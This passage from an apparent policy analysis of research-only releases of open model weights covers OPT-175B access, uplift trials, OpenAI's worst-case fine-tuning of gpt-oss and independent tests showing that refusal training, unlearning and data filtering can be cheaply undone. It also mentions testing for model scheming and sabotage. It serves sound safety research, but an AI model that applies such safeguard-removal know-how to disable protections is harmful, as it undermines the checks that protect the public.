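The statement is therefore better evidence about some kinds of misuse than others. OpenAI would have had a fair chance of noticing hobbyists sharing a GPT-2 spam tool on a well-known forum. It would probably have missed a criminal who used the model privately, because text carries no label showing what produced it. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time, which the company considered too inaccurate to use by itself. OpenAI also had little time to observe misuse, because the 774-million-parameter version, the closest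 public substitute for the full model, had been available for less than three months when the company released the full one.

OpenAI returned to the question in its May 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In its monitoring since the burst of discussion in spring 2019, OpenAI had found fewer instances of experimentation and no successful deployments. This time it also consulted professional threat analysts about the highest tier. They had seen no change since GPT-2's release in the kinds of operation that might benefit from language models. They thought such models might not yet be worth much investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and because their output was hard to control. OpenAI warned that more reliable models could change this.

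The follow-up is better evidence than the original statement because the full model had been public for six months by then and the analysts could draw on sources that OpenAI couldn't access. It is consistent with GPT-2's release having done little immediate harm. It also suggests that misuse was rare because a propagandist still had to read and discard much of what GPT-2 wrote, and might have found it just as easy to pay people to write.

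### GROVER and its thirty research teams

GROVER, the detector that Middlebury used, also had a restricted release in 2019. Its developers published the smaller versions and gave the weights of the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that researchers need a strong generator of fake news to build defences, and that offering only an interface would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder that research.

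Zellers also expected little misuse, but not because of anything the 30 teams had done. The largest GROVER model had cost only about $35,000 to train, so he reasoned that a serious adversary would train a bigger one instead of using his. Its articles also still needed a lot of human work to serve as propaganda. These arguments about incentives are sensible, but they apply less well to an adversary with no money or expertise, who might want a free model.

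He was uneasy about the vetting. The team checked every applicant's information, which took a lot of time, and it had made up the rules itself. Another group releasing a stronger model the next day could have chosen quite different rules.

### OPT-175B and its 668 recipients

Meta gave OPT-175B to far more people. It built the 175-billion-parameter model to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance, so that outside researchers could study such a model directly. In May 2022, Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that smaller versions would be open to everyone, while the full model would go to academic researchers, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Its licence ruled out commercial use, in part to prevent misuse.

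Twelve weeks later Meta reported the results in *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022). More than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for the model. Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address at a university or industrial laboratory, and described their planned research in detail. Staff checked each request by hand for accuracy and consistency before sending a download link. Even a legitimate user outside research, such as a novelist or a small business, would have had little chance of approval. By late July Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. An entity may contain several researchers, so more than 668 people probably had access.

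Meta listed eleven examples of what applicants wanted to do with OPT-175B. Most were scientific or technical: designing proteins, proving mathematical lemmas, classifying clinical data, compressing files, answering scientific questions, translating languages with little available text, and finding ideas for quantum physics. Others wanted to use language models to interpret other kinds of data, or to analyse bias in survey interviews. The closest to misuse was moderating online platforms, which is defensive work. None of the eleven aimed to find out how someone might do harm with the model. The list is a selection, so other applicants may have proposed such work, but it suggests that most did not apply mainly to study misuse.

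Meta had already tested OPT-175B for some harmful behaviour itself. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, had the model continue each of 10,000 prompts 25 times and found that it was more likely to produce toxic language than either GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. They called adversarial prompts "trivial to find" and considered the technology premature for commercial use. They chose not to add measures against toxicity or bias, because their main aim was to reproduce GPT-3. Outside researchers therefore could not test how easily such safeguards could be removed.

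*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) later examined OPT-175B for misuse. People rated the quality and style of disinformation written by six models, including OPT-175B. The models had to restate a given narrative and write messages that would divide groups. The evaluators chose the six for their scores at summarising news articles and did not single out OPT-175B as a likely tool for propagandists. Like Cornell's surveys, the study measured how good a model's text was. Several of the other models were available only as hosted services, so this kind of test did not require the weights.

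### What the findings could contribute to a release decision

In August 2019 OpenAI said that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to publish the largest GPT-2. The partners could supply only findings. Cornell gave OpenAI a reason to think that the last release would add little. Middlebury's result, taken alone, counted against release, but it was a weaker reason to withhold one more version because people could already fine-tune the others.

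OpenAI had to look among public users to learn how often misuse occurred. It could do so before releasing the full model only because it had published weaker versions first. Those versions were imperfect substitutes, since OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably. But the evidence from readers and the evidence from public use supported each other. If readers could barely distinguish the two largest versions, people with bad intentions were likely to find them similarly useful, so the lack of visible misuse of one was some reason to expect little misuse of the other. This inference would have been much weaker if the full model had been much better than the next largest version.

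Other developers also limited what OpenAI could achieve by waiting. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and a group at Brown University went on to publish a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work because a motivated actor could reproduce the results. Replication by others lowers the marginal risk of release, so it would have been a reason to release GPT-2 even if the partners had found the model more dangerous.

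For OPT-175B, the link between the research and any decision is much looser. In July 2022 Meta said that it would gather feedback from researchers before it considered extending access beyond research, and it had set no date. Meta learned a good deal from the applications about the benefits of access, but they were a poor source on misuse. Hearing of no misuse by the 668 recipients would barely have changed a sensible estimate of how common misuse would be among the public. Meta had also published smaller versions of OPT, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, and could have watched what people did with them, but its two announcements mention no such monitoring. Many malicious users would have found the full model less convenient than GPT-2 anyway, because Meta's own software needed 16 specialised Nvidia chips to run it, whereas the Middlebury team had fine-tuned GPT-2 overnight on one modest machine.

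## What researchers can learn about a model's dangerous capabilities

OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would be used to write propaganda, and its research partners could test this fairly directly by having the model write articles and showing them to readers. Developers now worry more that models will help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, which researchers can't test by carrying out a real attack. They instead use safer tasks that resemble parts of one. They can give the model questions that software can grade, ask experts to play the attacker, or compare how well people perform with the model and without it. Researchers who have the weights can also train the model to be as harmful as possible before testing it.

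### Whom each test imitates

In an automated test, the model answers questions or works through a task on a computer, and software marks the result. Zhang gives two examples from biology: LAB-Bench, which has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills such as interpreting figures, and the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions that virologists wrote about practical laboratory problems. These tests are cheap to repeat, so they are the easiest way to compare a new model with those the public already has. In effect, they imitate someone who asks an expert's question and accepts the answer without following up.

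A poor score used to be reassuring, since a model that knew less than a biologist was unlikely to replace one. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says that benchmarks alone are no longer enough. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on problems in their own specialities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with twelve other open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, all thirteen scored between 48% and 61%. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert, so the test can still rank these models but can't rule out that they are dangerous.

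In expert red-teaming, specialists use the model as an attacker with their skills and time might. They ask follow-up questions, correct its mistakes and judge whether the resulting plan would work. Zhang cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which suggested that the model could speed up research but not produce truly new insights. A multiple-choice test could not support that judgement. However, the results of red-teaming depend heavily on which experts take part and what resources they have.

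An uplift trial compares how well two groups perform, one with the model and one with only other tools. It is the only one of these designs that measures uplift directly. Ideally, researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. The trial simulates use by people like its participants, who are usually novices.

| Design | Threat actor it imitates | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
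|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Someone who asks expert questions and accepts the answers | How the model compares with other models and with experts on fixed tasks | Whether a person could make use of the answers |
| Expert red-teaming | A specialist with the testers' skills and time | That the model can help with some harmful task | How much it would help less skilled people |
| Uplift trial | People like the participants | How much the model improves on their other tools | Other kinds of people, longer efforts and later tools |
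| Worst-case fine-tuning | A well-funded team able to retrain the model | Roughly the most that the weights can do | How many attackers could get that far |

All four designs help a developer estimate an attempt's chance of success, but only for the kind of person the test imitates. They don't help estimate how many attempts people will make.

Developers are often vague about which threat actors they have in mind. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing power on an attack. Others mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe them at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, had disclosed little on the subject.

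The assumed threat actor can change a result a good deal. On one multi-step biology task, Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt, but 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts. The higher figure applies to an attacker who has time for three attempts and can tell which is best, while a novice in a hurry would get something closer to the lower figure.

### Training a model to do its worst

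Casper and colleagues argue that testing only the released version of an open-weight model is not enough, because users can alter it. A model that refuses a question scores zero on it even if it could have answered correctly. In a worst-case test, testers therefore train the model to comply with harmful requests. They may then train it further on tasks from the dangerous field, give it tools such as a web browser, and let it make several attempts.

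The result is an upper estimate of what attackers could do, because it assumes they have as much skill, data and computing power as the testers. Most attackers have less of all three. If the retrained model does no better than models that are already public, a weaker attacker is unlikely to gain much from the release. A high result is harder to interpret because it shows what a capable team could get from the weights, and perhaps share as a retrained copy, but not how many such teams exist or what a novice could do with the copy.

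### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. OpenAI's staff played the attacker, using the company's best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes repeated attempts and training rewards the good ones.

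Rewarding the model for compliance cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, the team then trained it to use a web browser, answer questions from public and internal collections, and find errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory procedures. For hacking, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.

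Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which helps show marginal risk, the risk gpt-oss added beyond that of models already available. They also compared the retrained model with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The public could not download o3, so this second comparison helps show how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms.

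| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems with unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
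| Hacking | Lower, or equal at zero | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped OpenAI run four more biology tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time, misusing tools and giving up too early. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the exercises on simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching a downloaded program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network could not. Newer open-weight models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, are much better at hacking,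 so these scores don't indicate what current models can do.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available to the public, but would not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The main weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be close to its most dangerous but did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which might have done better with the same training. This error makes the release look riskier than it was, so it does not undermine OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk.

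More worryingly, OpenAI may have underestimated how dangerous the model could be made. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that further training on biology texts might have added knowledge that their method could not. Like Tse and colleagues, they also warn that small increases in risk could add up over successive releases.

Few approved researchers could repeat this test. OpenAI's team had private data, a large budget and the system the company uses to train its own reasoning models. A university group with the same weights and a few thousand dollars would probably reach a lower level of dangerous capability. If that group reported that it could not make the model more dangerous, the developer would learn much less than OpenAI learned from its own attempt.

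### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling in July 2026, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. Before the release, the company tested the model itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests.

Thinking Machines' internal tests of Inkling covered weapons and hacking, other harmful requests, and harmful prompts paired with similar-looking harmless ones. The paired prompts came in 17 languages and included images and audio. According to the *Inkling Model Card*, the weapons and hacking tests examined both the model's knowledge and its help with procedures. Thinking Machines says the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

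Four outside organisations tested Inkling for different risks. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. Apollo Research looked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage by the model itself. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking, so its work is the most relevant to what a malicious expert could do with the model. Thinking Machines reports that none of the four found a capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

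Thinking Machines does not say whether these organisations held the weights. "Early access" could mean copies of the files or an account on the company's servers, and the company describes the fine-tuning as its own work. The assessment is therefore evidence of what outside testing can contribute before a release, but it doesn't show that giving outsiders the weights added anything.

The fine-tuning also seems to have been less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training Inkling to stop refusing, but not training it to become better at biology or hacking. This imitates attackers who can remove the model's refusals, a much larger group than those who could repeat what OpenAI did, but it is a weaker test of how dangerous the model could become. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also gives no scores, so readers cannot check how close the comparison was.

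Reflection AI's tests offer a partial check on the claim that Inkling did not stand far above other open-weight models, and the results fit that claim. On 107 text-only questions from the current version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Inkling scored 55.5%, second among the thirteen open-weight models and just behind GLM-5.2 at 56.4%. On a broader molecular biology test, it scored 51.8%, well behind Kimi K3 at 59.3%. At least one of the thirteen, GLM-5.3, came out after Inkling, so the comparison is not quite the one Thinking Machines faced in July.

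### Trials with and without the model

An early study of open weights shows why a comparison group matters. In *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access* (2023), Anjali Gopal and colleagues describe a hackathon in which 17 people put malicious questions to Meta's Llama 2 and to a copy fine-tuned to comply. The ordinary model usually refused, while the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. The study showed that fine-tuning changed what the model would tell people, but without a group that used only a search engine, it could not show whether they learned more than they could have found online.

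Later trials have had better comparison groups. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 15 red teams to plan a biological attack using either AI and the web or the web alone. It found no significant difference between the two groups. The table lists the more informative trials from 2025 and 2026, and Reflection AI's trial, which a developer used in a release decision.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Result | Uncertainty |
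|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks in a laboratory | Internet only | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Calvin Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours on a computer-based problem | Internet only | Accuracy of over 17% with AI, about 5% without | Odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87 |
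| Pilot trial listed by Gupta and colleagues | 10 people in a laboratory | People without AI | The AI group tended to do better | Too small to be conclusive |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices, five hours on a written plan | Another open-weight model | Mean score of 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 | Not statistically significant |

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial, but only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Given the interval in the table, AI might have cut the completion rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers had designed the trial for much higher completion rates, about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

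The trial's other results suggest some benefit from AI. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. That gap was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

The providers' safety filters were switched off, so the trial was closer to the conditions of an open-weight release. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and the trial did not test whether they could have set one up themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

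AI made a much larger difference in the computer-based trial. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI, which is an increase of between three and four times. The headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds. Calvin Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

AI did not help participants with one long virology problem. They scored an average of 0.53 with it and 0.58 without it. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper and suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage, although a mistake in the instructions also weakened the comparison. If they are right, AI helped elsewhere partly by finding the right information, and it would help less if someone already had a good source.

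Reflection AI tested whether Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3, which the public could already use. That is a reasonable question about marginal risk, but the trial could not measure how much more either model helped than having no model, because every participant had one. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

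Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons, but the trial is too small to support that conclusion. If one novice in 20 could succeed with a model, a group of ten would include no such person about 60% of the time. Refusals may also have lowered the scores. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, more than all but one of the other models. If the version in the trial behaved similarly, its users might have done better with a copy fine-tuned to comply.

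Developers of hosted models publish uplift figures too. Gupta and colleagues cite ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cautions that such figures come from small samples and lack confidence intervals, so apparent rises and falls between models may be noise. A developer also cannot simply rank the results of different trials because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, some trials measure written answers and others measure laboratory work.

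### From the testers to the public

An expert's success with a model may not carry over to novices. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that measured uplift is large for obtaining information, substantial for designing something harmful, and low and uncertain for the whole operation. A red team that gets accurate information from a model has tested the part where AI helps most. The mistaken forecasts for Hong and colleagues' trial suggest that the team can't reliably judge whether a novice could do the rest. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected those forecasts from 30 forecasters with outstanding records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

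A model that helps experts but not novices would still be a reason for concern. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a state or a similarly well-equipped group may gain relatively less because it is already capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more in its hands. Trials provide little evidence about such people. METR notes that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the task is to produce something new.

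Conversely, failure in a short test does not prove that the public would fail. In the computer-based trial, the AI group's scores on most tests kept rising as the hours passed, while the internet-only group's barely changed, so a shorter trial would have found less uplift. METR says outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Once the weights are public, attackers have that time and can use any tools other people build.

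More practice with AI would not necessarily have helped the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, which suggests that they missed some of what it could do. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. For work done by hand, better tools or better models may matter more than longer conversations with the same model.

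Good trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people working full-time for more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. METR assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so it limits the proposal to releases that can reasonably be reversed, unlike a public release of weights.

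A developer could instead finish the trial during a research-only stage, if that stage were long enough. The two weeks for which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 would not have covered even the laboratory work. If the developer cannot wait, it can compare the new model with one that participants used in an earlier trial. If the two models scored similarly on automated tests, including after worst-case fine-tuning of both, the earlier result would be a rough guide to how much the new model would help a novice. If the new model scored much higher, the developer would have no good estimate.

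## What researchers can learn about removing a model's safeguards

How much a model helps an attacker depends partly on the attacker, so the results of a capability test may not hold for people unlike the testers. Findings about weaknesses in the safeguards built into the weights are much more likely to hold for those people, because the weaknesses are in the files themselves. If a university team trains away a model's refusals in March and the developer publishes the same weights in June, anyone who downloads them gets a model with the same weakness.

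The provider of a hosted model can repair such a weakness for every user at once. Tse and colleagues point out that a repair to an open-weight model helps only if downstream developers adopt it, and a malicious user would keep the old version. Finding a weakness is therefore most useful during the research-only stage, when the developer can still change the files or withhold them. If the developer changes them, somebody has to test the new version, because the researchers tested files that the public will never receive.

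This kind of testing is also the best reason to give researchers the weights and not just an account. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, safeguards researchers at the UK AI Security Institute name full-access audits and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques. An auditor who can only send requests and read answers cannot assess what happens when someone modifies the model. Hosted fine-tuning is a partial substitute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the provider's fine-tuning service.

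### Four kinds of safeguard

Developers protect models in several ways, and holding the weights makes some of these much easier to defeat than others.

| Safeguard | What it does | How it has fared against people who hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitors outside the weights | Screen requests and answers | Users can simply run the model without them |
| Trained refusals | Teach the model to decline harmful requests | Researchers have removed them cheaply, even from large models |
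| Removal of knowledge after training | Suppresses what the model has already learned | Testers have usually restored the knowledge with little further training |
| Filtering of training data | Keeps dangerous material from the model in the first place | More resistant in several tests, but the results are mixed |

External filters are still worth supplying. The UK AI Security Institute considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and other companies can build them into their products. But a determined user can switch them off, and researchers don't need a research-only stage to discover that.

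Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites a team that undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, for under $200 in computing. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a recipient of the weights who only wanted a better translator might discover the problem by accident.

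Attempts to remove knowledge after training go further, but they often hide the knowledge instead of erasing it, which helps explain why a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Methods that do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, according to Casper and colleagues, and few people would want to use a model weakened that much.

### Inventors' claims and independent tests

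The inventors of these defences usually report much better results than outsiders later find. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often say that a defence withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers have attacked these defences, the best have withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

A step is one adjustment of the weights and usually draws on several examples, so these two figures are not strictly comparable and the gap may be smaller than it looks. However, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the inventors' claims in steps too, and for some individual defences the gap is clear.

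*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and described it as the first to withstand the rigorous red-teaming its inventors considered. They tested it against 28 attacks and claimed it resisted up to 5,000 training steps. Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced another method, RepNoise, the same year. Their protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

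Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the models that the inventors had published. They used only the kinds of attack that the inventors claimed their methods could resist, often changing very little. For RepNoise, they ran the original test five times, with random variation between runs. In two versions of the test, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Repeated runs also defeated TAR's protection. The inventors of RepNoise had reported their result accurately, and Qi and colleagues could reproduce it, but it was one result from a wide range. An attacker can keep trying and use the most successful attempt.

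Hossain and colleagues then put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of attack, with 40 tries at each. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, supplied by the defences' inventors. A grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to how far they complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack that lowered its score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit on lost ability matters because some attacks leave a model that complies with every request but can no longer do much, so it is not very dangerous.

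Outsiders probably do better because they start from different assumptions. An inventor chooses some attacks, builds a defence against them and then tests it, often against similar attacks. Casper and colleagues observe that several well-known defences were trained against only a narrow class of tampering. An outsider has no stake in the defence and is more likely to try something its inventor didn't think of. A developer that tests its own safeguards is in the inventor's position, even if it is careful and honest.

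Most of this outside testing happened after the models were public. A research-only stage would let the same people do it while the developer could still act on the results. That would be a change from normal practice. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since done so with Inkling.

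### Filtering the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using a list of suspicious terms and, in some versions, a program that judged the documents containing those terms. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

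The team then tested the models with harmless questions on biology related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these, and about as well on everything else. They still did worse after the team tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. They withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the defences that the team used for comparison.

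O'Brien and colleagues reported that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example by a search tool. Adding a defence after training helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied information. The models were also too weak to compete with others of their size. The team warned that its attacks gave only a lower bound on how badly a filtered model could behave, since better attacks probably exist.

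*Deep Ignorance* also reports on a defence that its own team developed, so the later work matters. How well filtering works seems to depend heavily on what the developer is trying to remove. Casper and colleagues, whose paper shares two lead authors with *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that it can work for whole fields of science but not for toxic language, willingness to help with harmful requests or narrower scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because expert advice requires precise facts found in few documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude from almost any text. OpenAI tried a form of filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

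Filtering's advantage over other defences also varies. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, filtering out whole documents was only 1.5 times as resistant to being undone as a leading method of removing knowledge after training, while filtering out individual words and phrases was 13 times as resistant. The more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* therefore does not apply to filtering in general.

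In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in forms that left each model's behaviour unchanged, and found that this altered how fast the models learned. Before the rewriting, the filtered model had reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions used in training, and the unfiltered one 68.9%. After it, the filtered model reached 69.3%. The team could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

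The paper calls the original resistance an artefact of how the weights happened to be written. That claim goes further than the evidence, though the discussion section is somewhat more cautious and limits the conclusion to these runs. There were only three runs of each kind, each under 300 steps, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. On questions outside the training data, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, so some of the gap may have remained. Still, a developer that had relied on the original result would want to know that an easy change could remove much of the difference.

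Undoing filtering looks cheap in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences, with viral sequences withheld. Restoring almost all of the lost ability cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. They estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

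The condition about data may be the more serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Maiwald and colleagues left this cost out because most protein data is public. The computing required may also be greater for leading models, since it rose with model size in the protein study. But the evidence on large models is limited because, apart from OpenAI's discouraging result with gpt-oss, all these studies used models of 6.9 billion parameters or fewer.

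*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a new defence that combines filtering with training that repeatedly pushes the model away from the unwanted subject. At about one billion parameters, a model trained this way needed 20 times as much further training as one protected by filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical text. That was still only about a ten-thousandth of the text used in the model's original training. The result is promising, but it comes from the method's inventors. An outside team with the weights could now test the method independently, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR.

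### What a cost estimate says about public misuse

When researchers report that they removed a model's safeguards for $100, the developer learns that many people could afford to do the same. The price is a poor guide to how many will, because many people who can afford the means to do harm never use them.

The estimate still helps identify which threat actors a safeguard might stop. A defence that raised the cost of removal from $100 to $10,000 would put it beyond the budget of Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher, but the small criminal group could still afford it. However, most published figures cover only computing. Removal also takes data, time and skill, and a specialist may not notice how much skill the work required.

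AI is reducing the skill needed to remove safeguards. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if an attacker has a model that can help with the engineering, tamper resistance mostly increases the resources the attacker needs. Current models can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a removal that needed a specialist in 2024 may not need one now.

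Many people will not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. The average user's ability therefore matters less than whether anyone is able and willing to remove the safeguards and share the result. If 1,000 people could do this, and each independently had a 1% chance of doing it and posting the copy, at least one copy would almost certainly appear. If a better defence left only 50 people able to do it, the chance would fall to about 40%, and with five people it would be about 5%.

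On these assumptions, making removal ten times harder achieves little if thousands of people can still manage it, but a lot if only a handful can, or if it delays the first altered copy until defenders have had time to prepare. A research-only stage can help a developer judge which case applies by showing what sort of team succeeded and how much effort that team needed. The 1% in the example is a guess about people's intentions, and vetted researchers cannot supply a better one.

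### Why a failed attempt is weak assurance

When researchers fail to remove a safeguard, the safeguard may be strong, or the team may have been unlucky, short of time or committed to the wrong approach. As in the earlier example of a search for a weakness, how much researchers can learn from the failure depends largely on how likely the team was to remove a weak safeguard.

Past tests suggest that safeguards are often less likely to hold than they seem. TAR's inventors tried 28 attacks, but most were variations on a single approach. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports tests of three models, including one trained with safety in mind from the start and another designed to lose its usefulness if someone fine-tuned it for harm. All three gave substantially more harmful answers under attacks that took fewer resources and no further training. A team that had tried only fine-tuning might have reported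 that such safeguards held.

Casper and colleagues warn that without common standards for testing, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations. Letting researchers choose their own attacks reduces this problem, but it makes their failed attempts harder to compare, because one team's two weeks without success may represent much less effort than another's.

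Qi and colleagues suggest describing results the way testers rate safes. One American rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise report that three specialists with a stated budget and range of methods failed to remove a model's safeguards in a month. That would be useful evidence that the safeguards can withstand an attacker with similar resources. It would be much weaker evidence about the public as a whole, which includes people with more time and different ideas. They can also keep working on the same files for years, using methods invented after the researchers' attempt.

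## What researchers report and what they hold back

A weakness that researchers find during the research-only stage can affect the release only if they tell the developer in time. They usually have reasons to. Breaking a safeguard makes for a good paper and helps a researcher's career, many researchers feel a duty to warn others, and some developers pay for such findings. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward in a programme on biological risks to $50,000. The reward is for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse.

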